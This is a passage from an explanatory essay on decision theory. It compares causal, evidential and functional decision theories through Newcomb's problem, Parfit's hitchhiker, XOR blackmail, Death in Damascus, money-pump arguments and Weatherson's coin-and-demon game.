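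Yudkowsky and Soares regard these difficulties as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. A deliberating agent is in a similar position, because she does not yet know what her procedure will return. This is a good answer while she is unsure, but she could perhaps then use ordinary conditional probabilities, which would turn FDT into an evidential theory about the outputs of procedures. She also may not stay unsure for long, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a functional reasoner to be almost certain that she will take one box.

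Schwarz asks why the decision-maker shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a related proposal, in which she imagines using a different procedure, because the predictor has modeled the procedure she actually uses. For the forecast to match her act, she would still have to imagine that procedure returning something else.

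Causal reasoners also consider cases that cannot arise. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to make the theory exact, describes a deterministic agent simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one does, she loses $1. All three will do the same thing, so she will never lose the $1. But a causal reasoner treats the other two copies' choices as fixed. If both press the button, her press adds nothing, and if neither does, it costs her $1. Unless she is certain that they will press it, she doesn't press it and gets nothing.

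The functional reasoner presses the button and gets $1,000, but her supposition is stranger than the causal reasoner's. The causal reasoner supposes that one copy presses the button alone. She has no reason to expect this, but it could happen without any change in mathematics if the copy's hardware failed. The functional reasoner supposes a change in mathematics, which happens in no possible world.

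### Which processes run the same procedure?

An agent who knows how to suppose that her algorithm gave a different output must still work out where that output would make a difference. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she would recognize her own algorithm in her opponent's program if that program were written in another language or if someone had disguised it.

Two procedures can give the same output in one case without computing the same function. Suppose an agent is playing against a machine that cooperates with everyone. If she cooperates, their outputs match, but the machine would have cooperated whatever her procedure returned. To run the same function, the machine would have to match her outputs across a range of inputs. Even then, it might reach them by different steps, as two programs can sort the same lists by different methods. Mathematicians would say those programs compute the same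 function, but an agent who cares about shared reasoning might not think that is enough.

Partial similarity is easy to handle if she knows exactly how the other process is related to hers. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent's graph needs an arrow from her output to the opponent's act, along with a random variable for whether the opponent copies or reverses her output:

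- Output "cooperate": 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Output "defect": 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should therefore cooperate, as she should whenever the opponent copies her more than 75% of the time.

But most people who resemble us are not copying us. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who hates exercise but wants to be fit. She values skipping the gym today at $1,000 and getting fit, which would take a few dozen visits, at $1,000,000. They say a causal reasoner would skip the gym, because going today wouldn't make her future selves go. A functional reasoner would go, assuming she will face the same decision next week and make it the same way.

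Next week, though, she may be tired or busy. If the input to her procedure includes every detail of her day, she will never face the same input twice, and her decision today determines nothing about next week. If it includes only the fact that she would rather stay at home, her decision may determine what many people do, including strangers. The formula for FDT doesn't specify how much detail to include. She could measure similarity by how strongly the decisions are correlated, but then she would be relying on the same evidence as an evidential reasoner, and a lesion can produce a strong correlation too.

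### The hitchhiker in town

The effect of ignoring observations is clearest in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case about a traveler stranded in the desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a passing driver will rescue the agent only if the agent agrees to pay $1,000 once they reach the city, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential reasoner would pay, because she is already safe. The driver can usually tell this in advance and leaves her in the desert. A functional reasoner compares the possible outputs of her procedure:

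- Output "pay": 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Output "refuse": 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She therefore pays. But she does this calculation at a cash machine in the city, when she already knows she survived. Its second line gives a 99% probability that she died in the desert.

*Operationalizing FDT* connects this to an ambiguity in the do-operator. After deleting the arrows into a variable, an agent could keep everything she has observed, or she could forget whatever she has observed downstream of the variable. With physical causes, it makes no difference which she does, because she can't have observed the effects of an act she has yet to perform. In the hitchhiker's logical graph, however, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and she has already observed it. Whether she pays depends on whether she forgets it:

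| | Keep downstream observations | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incoming arrows | Refuse | Pay |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuse (this is EDT) | Pay |

The post leaves open which of the two ways of forgetting is better. They lead to different choices in a logical version of XOR blackmail, a problem in which paying an extortionist would be evidence of a good outcome but would not help bring it about.

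Forgetting in this sense only means leaving a fact out of the comparison. The hitchhiker still remembers the drive, and she doesn't think that her payment sends a signal into the past. The driver predicts what she would do if she reached the city, which has a definite answer even if she never gets there. MacDermott and colleagues recommend setting up all such problems this way. If a predictor had to forecast what an agent will actually do and reveal the forecast, the agent could make every forecast false by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing".

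Schwarz gives a less appealing case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Someone is sure that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so under FDT she should have them. A causal reasoner would not have children and would have a much better life. Being born takes the place of the ride to the city, so it is hard to accept the hitchhiker's reasoning and reject this. A functional reasoner could deny that her father's choice was the same as hers, but that brings back the question of how much detail to include.

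The arrows in these graphs do not follow the order of events. The driver's decision came before the payment, yet it is downstream of the procedure that determines the payment. In a causal graph, we can work out much about the arrows from the order of events. Logical arrows have to be worked out some other way, and *Operationalizing FDT* suggests several.

One suggestion is to use the order in which an agent works things out. She would return to a state of knowledge from before she knew the relevant facts, and check which of them were independent given the others. This replaces the time of events with the time of discovery, which may differ between agents. Another suggestion is to treat two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure. An agent could apply this test to facts she already knows. But shared structure is symmetric, so it cannot by itself show which fact depends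 on the other. A reader of the post also asked how this test could represent facts that count against each other, since a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

The outcome of a game can depend on which player's choice is treated as depending on the other's. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person perfectly. Knowing this, the person writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1. The person does better by treating the program's number as dependent on her own, although she is much worse at predicting. The timing of the moves doesn't settle which number depends on the other, because both players could write at the same moment.

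### Who controls whom?

Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* describes logical dependence as a kind of control. Suppose the perfect copies from its twin case each stand at a whiteboard, light-years apart. If one of them wants certain words to appear on the other's board, she only has to write them on her own. She could not make the boards differ even for ten million dollars.

This control is oddly symmetrical. Carlsmith calls each copy the other's puppet, but adds that it is truer to say that neither is a puppet. Soares replies that the puzzle comes from using "you" for only one of the two bodies. If both run the same process on the same inputs, there is no further fact about which one is you, and it's unsurprising that the process moves both bodies.

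Soares also distinguishes a whole mind from the smaller procedure that makes a particular decision. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Two strangers might do the same simple calculation and both choose the stag. On Soares's view, the calculation controls both choices, and neither hunter controls the other. If the hunters had to draw identical pictures without conferring, they would fail, because drawing a picture involves much more of each person's mind.

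Carlsmith suspected that this was largely a disagreement about the best way to talk, and the two agree that the copies should cooperate. But Soares's description limits how much of the past can depend on a choice. Soares denies personally controlling the past. On this description, the decision procedure controls what comes after each place where it runs, which may have included a predictor's reasoning yesterday. Nothing before the earliest instance depends on the procedure. Logical dependence connects the instances, even when they run at different times, and ordinary causes carry the effects forward from each one.

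Someone might object that nobody controls a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, so if the objection worked, it would also show that a causal reasoner doesn't control what she does.

### Is this still causal reasoning?

MacDermott and colleagues suggest thinking of FDT as a version of CDT with a logical notion of causality. Schwarz considers a similar classification. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce all evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. If functional reasoners merely disagree with them about what would happen, FDT is a special case of the same theory. But its supporters would then have to defend some surprising counterfactuals. For example, an agent who can see that a box is empty would have to accept that if she took only that box, she would find a million dollars in it.

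Schwarz thinks the classification fails anyway, because a functional reasoner sometimes evaluates an act by considering cases in which she doesn't perform it. He makes this point about blackmail, and it also applies to the hitchhiker. When the hitchhiker evaluates refusing to pay, she mostly considers cases in which she dies in the desert and never gets the chance to refuse. She must therefore be supposing something about her procedure rather than supposing that she refuses, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse.

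Logical dependence also fails the usual tests for causation, including Woodward's intervention test. Someone could reprogram both calculators to show 7337, but this would change which function they compute, not the sum. Reutlinger distinguishes causal from non-causal dependence partly by whether it has a direction in time, and dependence on a sum has none because the sum doesn't occur at any particular time.

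Applying Pearl's machinery to logical dependence does not make it causal, because the do-operator works the same way whether the variables record rainfall or prime numbers. We can test a causal arrow, for example by turning the knob on a grill and seeing whether the flame changes, but a functional reasoner has no such test for her logical arrows.

A causal theorist could also use the word "cause" for logical dependence, and then cooperate with her twin for what she would call causal reasons. But she would have to distinguish physical causes from logical ones, because in this case the physical ones support defecting and the logical ones support cooperating.

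## Is causal reasoning the only coherent basis for choice?

Arguments about Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the smoking lesion often end with each side trusting its own verdicts. A defender of CDT could try to show that every alternative is incoherent, but "coherent" can mean several things, and a theory can be coherent in one sense but not another. It might mean that an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, that she never turns down free information, that nobody can exploit her preferences to take her money, or that she would stand by her choice after thinking about it.

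### Consistent preferences

Decision theorists often use a representation theorem to support the rule of maximizing expected utility. Such a theorem starts with conditions on preferences, for example that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, the theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities and utilities gives a higher expected utility to whatever she prefers. Jeffrey proved such a theorem for EDT, and Brad Armendt proved one for CDT.

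James Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both evidential and causal decision theory. Its formula uses the probability of a state on the supposition that the agent does an act, but the theorem doesn't specify the kind of supposition. If supposing means conditioning on the act, the agent maximizes evidential expected utility, and if it means imaging, she maximizes causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer might value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, while a two-boxer might value them at $500,000 and $501,000. Both agents can meet the theorem's conditions, so consistency doesn't favor either of them.

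We also learn little from these theorems about what an agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose evidence leads him to think a coin is 40% likely to land heads, but who is so confused about bets that he bets as if the figure were 60%. His preferences are consistent, although they don't match his beliefs. Vassend's requirement that evidence limit an agent's probabilities therefore has to come from outside the theorems.

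Consistency might also require that an option's value not depend on how we describe the states. Newcomb's problem looks different if the states are that the prediction is right and that it is wrong:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates if the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". If a causal theorist gave the first state a probability of 99% for both acts, she would calculate an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, the same as an evidential theorist. Lewis avoided this by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. Whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does, so it can't be part of a dependency hypothesis.

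Gibbard and Harper's formula avoids the mistake differently. An undecided agent is 50% confident that the opaque box is full, so she is 50% confident that the prediction would be right if she took one box, and also 50% confident that it would be right if she took both. The formula then gives the usual values of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. Sobel and Joyce later developed causal formulas that give the same answer for any set of states. Causal theorists therefore have to set up a problem more carefully than evidential theorists do, but they can be consistent. Elga's proof about deterministic laws is more troubling, though it shows only that causal theorists must give up one of two verdicts they want to keep.

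### Free information

Most people think that looking before you choose can't be a bad idea if looking is free. Skyrms presents a proof of this that goes back to Leonard Savage and I. J. Good. If K again stands for the factors outside the agent's influence, and e for a possible result of looking, the two plans are worth:

- Choose now: the maximum over acts A of Σ P(K) × u(A & K)
- Look first: Σ over results e of the maximum over acts A of Σ P(K) × P(e | K) × u(A & K)

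In the first plan, she picks one act for all the results, while in the second she picks the best act for each result. She could still pick the same act each time, so the second plan is worth at least as much as the first. For example, if a ball is equally likely to be under either of two cups and she wins $10 for guessing where it is, choosing now is worth $5 and looking first is worth $10.

The proof weights each K by its unconditional probability, as the causal formula does. An evidential reasoner uses P(K | A) instead, which is why the smoker in the earlier example would pay up to $293,000 to avoid a free scan. Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024) argues that only the causal theory respects the value of information.

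But the proof also assumes that the decision to look is not itself evidence about K. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses a case from Patrick Maher in which this assumption fails. A psychologist has put a quarter in a black box and another in a white box. You may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. You win 50 cents if you are right and lose $1 if you are wrong. Before deciding whether to bet, you may look in the white box for free. The psychologist has predicted whether you will look, and left the quarter in the black box heads up if he expected you to look.

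Suppose he is right 80% of the time, you start 50% confident of heads, and the quarter in the white box is no evidence about the other one. If you look, you will become 80% confident of heads and accept the bet, which will then seem worth 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.20. But a causal reasoner deciding whether to look still uses 50%. She values the bet at 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 and foresees that looking would lead her to take it. So she refuses to look, whereas an evidential reasoner would look.

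Causal decision theory respects the value of information only when the act of looking gives no evidence about things the agent can't influence. Evidential decision theory does worse, because a smoker who follows it avoids the scan even if the act of having it gives no evidence about the lesion.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that a modified causal theory never forbids a free look in a choice between looking and not looking. The theory permits only ratifiable acts, acts that are best by the causal formula when you suppose that you will do them. If you suppose that you will look, you are 80% confident of heads, so looking is worth $0.20 and not looking is worth nothing. Looking is therefore permissible. Not looking is also permissible with these numbers, because you are only 20% confident of heads if you suppose that you won't look.

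Andrew Bacon (2022) argues for CDT from an option's actual value, which is roughly how good things would in fact be if the agent took it. An agent who doesn't know these values should maximize her expectation of them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon shows that she does this only if she follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the actual value of taking both boxes is always $1,000 higher than the actual value of taking one, so the agent's expectation of it is also $1,000 higher.

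This works only if there is a fact about what each option would lead to, including the options she doesn't take, and "would" is not read in its backtracking sense. She also has to use the credences she has before choosing. If she instead estimates each option's actual value on the assumption that she takes it, she gets the evidential values. An evidential reasoner can therefore agree that actual value is what matters and still disagree about how to estimate it.

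### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

Defenders of expected utility often argue that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book, a series of deals that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) makes this kind of argument against CDT.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he can't make his choice unpredictable by randomizing. Whichever box he buys is therefore 25% likely to contain the money. Buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential reasoner buys neither.

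A causal reasoner ignores what his purchase would reveal. He knows that at least one box contains $3, since the seller can't have predicted that he would buy both. The probabilities he assigns to each box being full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. By his calculation, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents.

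An expected loss may not worry a causal theorist, because the two sides disagree about which expectations should guide choice. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if she offers them, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event. He therefore expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday and pays 20 cents to avoid the loss. He is now certain to lose 20 cents, though he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

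To defend himself by being unpredictable, the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable. If the seller predicts his choice correctly only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. He then values one of them at 5 cents or more above its price, while she expects to make 5.5 cents from the sale. People are rarely that hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against humans by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Tossing a coin would protect him from the original offer, but not from a seller who can see him toss it and then empties both boxes.

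### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance case has a similar structure. It adds a second choice to Newcomb's problem. After choosing her boxes, but before opening them, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that the predictor was right wins $1,000 if correct and loses $3,000 if not. Betting that the predictor was wrong wins $3,000 if correct and loses $1,000 if not.

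A causal reasoner takes both boxes. She is then 99% confident that the predictor was right, so she bets accordingly. The table compares her total winnings with those of three other plans:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $998,000 | $2,000 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $999,000 | $3,000 |
| One box, bet "right" | $1,001,000 | −$3,000 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $1,004,000 | $0 |

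The causal reasoner follows the first plan, but the second would have earned her $1,000 more whatever was in the box, so her own objection to one-boxing applies to her plan. An evidential reasoner follows the third plan, which is worse than the fourth in both columns, but she never accepted that objection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the causal theory by arguing that an agent directly controls only her current choice, so a sequence of choices is not itself one of her options. She can't choose her bet when she chooses her boxes, or change her boxes when she bets. Each choice is the best one available when she makes it, so the sequence is rational too.

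This is a good answer to the insurance case, and it also works for the 20-cent deal, because the buyer can't decide on Monday what he will do on Tuesday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer think the deal is harder to excuse than other conflicts between earlier and later choices. A participant in Newcomb's problem would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but she takes both boxes afterward, when she can no longer influence their contents. The buyer has no influence over the boxes on either day and disagrees with himself only because Tuesday's choice is no longer in the future.

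The reply about sequences doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one choice. But that offer doesn't refute two-boxing either, because it relies on the buyer using the causal formula and assigning a single probability to each box. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could instead use several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. Each box would then look like a bad purchase, and he would decline. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every distribution. A causal theorist can therefore refuse the offer and still two-box, though he has to give up ordinary expected utility to do so.

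### Blackmailing an evidential reasoner

Evidential reasoners are open to exploitation too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of these is true". A homeowner has heard a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who is good at predicting her finds out whether the rumor is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of the following holds:

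- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

If the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, then once she gets the letter, paying would show that she has no termites and refusing would show that she has them. The evidential value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000, so an evidential reasoner pays. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying can't change whether she has termites and would only cost her another $1,000. A functional reasoner also refuses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the case shows EDT to be what Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

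Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay get the letter whenever their houses are sound, so they lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to the blackmailer and $10,000 to termites. People who would refuse get the letter only when they have termites, and they never pay, so they lose only the $10,000. Refusing doesn't make termites more likely.

An evidential reasoner can foresee all this. Before any letter arrives, she would pay up to $990 to make herself unable to respond to one. If she can't do that, she will give in when a letter comes. So she disagrees with her later self, as the buyer does on Monday, and the disagreement costs her money.

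The evidentialist's best defense is that the letter has changed her evidence. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have ruined ones, so she should pay if she cares about how people in her position fare. This defense may be consistent, but it is not available to someone who rejects CDT simply because a clever predictor can make money from it.

### Choosing when Death can predict you

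Death in Damascus, the case used earlier to show that Jeffrey's test of ratifiability can leave an agent with no acceptable decision, is difficult for a causal reasoner because her opinion of each option changes as she becomes more likely to choose it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds dollar amounts to the case. As before, the man dies if he is in the same city as Death, who is now a perfect predictor and chose a city yesterday. Staying in Damascus is free, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and the man values his life at $1,000.

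Suppose that he is 90% confident that he will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. By the causal formula, the options are worth:

- Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks much better, so he becomes more confident that he will flee. But that also makes him more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. On Joyce's account, he should keep revising his confidence until recalculating no longer changes it. This happens when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, and both options are then worth $499.50. Joyce says either option is then permissible. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT at this point determines only what the man should believe.

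The man knows throughout that he is going to die. An evidential reasoner gives staying a value of $0 and fleeing −$1, so she stays in Damascus and saves the dollar. These values don't depend on how likely she thinks she is to make each choice, so she has no need to revise them.

A causal theorist can reply that the man is in a terrible position whatever he believes, and that regretting a choice doesn't show it was irrational. This reply is reasonable when every option is fatal. But in Ahmed's version, the man can pay $2 to let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin, so he has a 50% chance of surviving. After subtracting the $2 and an even chance of paying the $1 fare, the coin is worth $497.50. The evidential reasoner buys it, since she values both staying and fleeing at $0 or less.

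The causal reasoner always turns down the even chance of living. His probabilities for Death's being in Damascus and in Aleppo add up to 1, so the causal formula always gives at least one of the two cities a value of $499.50 or more. He therefore overvalues a choice that he knows will kill him, and the seller used the same weakness to sell him a box.

Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020) revises CDT to deal with unstable cases. An agent should attend to news about how much an act would improve matters and ignore news about how good things already are. To compare two acts, she supposes she does each in turn and works out how much better it is than the other would have been. If the man supposes he stays, staying is $999 worse than fleeing would have been. If he supposes he flees, fleeing is $1,001 worse than staying would have been. So he should prefer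 to stay. If he can buy the coin, he should prefer to buy it, because that would be at most $2.50 worse than either city.

This version still favors two-boxing, since taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, and it doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. But the buyer should still buy from the seller of boxes under this version, even though buying a box would be 25 cents worse than declining. If he declined, he would think both boxes were probably full and each worth well over a dollar more than its price, so he should prefer buying either box to declining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision instability an open problem, and reports an argument by Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer that solutions to it are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

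### Why aren't you rich?

The oldest complaint against CDT is that one-boxers foreseeably leave richer than two-boxers. Ahmed and Price conclude that CDT commits people to a choice that foreseeably does worse, and that taking one box is therefore rational.

Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The predictor offers a million dollars only to people who are going to leave the $1,000 behind, so a two-boxer never had the chance to win it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a one-boxer who wins the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Schwarz also accepts that the rational participants leave with less money.

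It would be circular to call one-boxing irrational only because CDT rejects it, but the reply can instead rest on the fact that any theory can do badly if someone decides to punish it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone could design a decision problem that pays people for using a rival theory. They think it is worse for a theory to lead people to give money away when they could have left without losing anything. By that standard, a two-boxer has done nothing wrong in Newcomb's problem, but the buyer of the boxes has, and so has the homeowner who pays the blackmailer.

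Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which an evidential reasoner predictably earns less than someone who follows Gallow's theory. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She says "Up" or "Down" aloud. A demon who has already predicted her strategy hears this and guesses how the coin landed, trying to be right. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
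|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, anyone would say "Up". If it lands tails and the demon expected her to say "Up" then too, he can't infer the result from her word, so he guesses at random and she gets an average of 34. If he expected "Down" after tails and she says it, he guesses tails and she gets 44. An evidential reasoner therefore says "Down" after tails. The demon can always infer the result from what she says, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

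On Gallow's theory, she should say "Up" after tails as well. The demon then always has to guess, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. If foreseeable riches show that a theory is right, this game counts against EDT. Weatherson doesn't think the game counts against EDT, and concludes that evidentialists can't use the argument from riches against CDT. EDT would earn more on average if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though that prize is available only after heads, when the two theories agree.

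Ian Wells constructed a game in which an evidential reasoner pays to restrict her own later choice. Ahmed objected that comparing her with a causal reasoner is unfair, because the two expect to choose differently later and so start with different evidence. Weatherson answers that reasoners in Newcomb's problem also start with different evidence, since a committed one-boxer expects a full box and a committed two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference makes a comparison unfair, then the argument for evidential reasoning from the greater wealth of one-boxers fails in Newcomb's problem too.

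An evidentialist can still defend saying "Down" in Weatherson's game by comparing the player only with others who have the same evidence. By the time she speaks, she knows that the coin landed tails. Among players who have seen tails, those who say "Down" get 44 and those who say "Up" average 34. The average of 127 includes wins after heads, which are no longer possible for her.

This reply depends on a choice of whom to compare. A causal theorist compares each person with what she herself would have received if she had acted differently, with the same money in the boxes. An evidentialist compares people who have the same evidence when they choose. Functional decision theorists compare people from the start, before the evidence comes in. The rows below show who does better by each standard:

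| | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Weatherson's game, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state of the world | Two-boxers | Those who refuse | Depends on what the demon predicted |
| Same evidence when choosing | One-boxers | Those who pay | Those who say "Down" |
| Same starting point | One-boxers | Those who refuse | Those who say "Up" |

Sjölander's measure of performance, the average payoff if everyone followed a given theory, belongs in the last row. Sjölander proves that even by this measure, no theory that recommends the same act to everyone beats CDT if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the predictor responds to how people think. If the predictor works by simulating participants, as in Neal's version, much of the conflict would disappear, because a participant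 who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

The standard in the last row counts everything a way of choosing earns, so it may seem the natural one. It also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver even though she already knows she is safe in the city. A causal theorist can agree that she was lucky to be the kind of person who would pay and still see no reason for her to hand over the money now.
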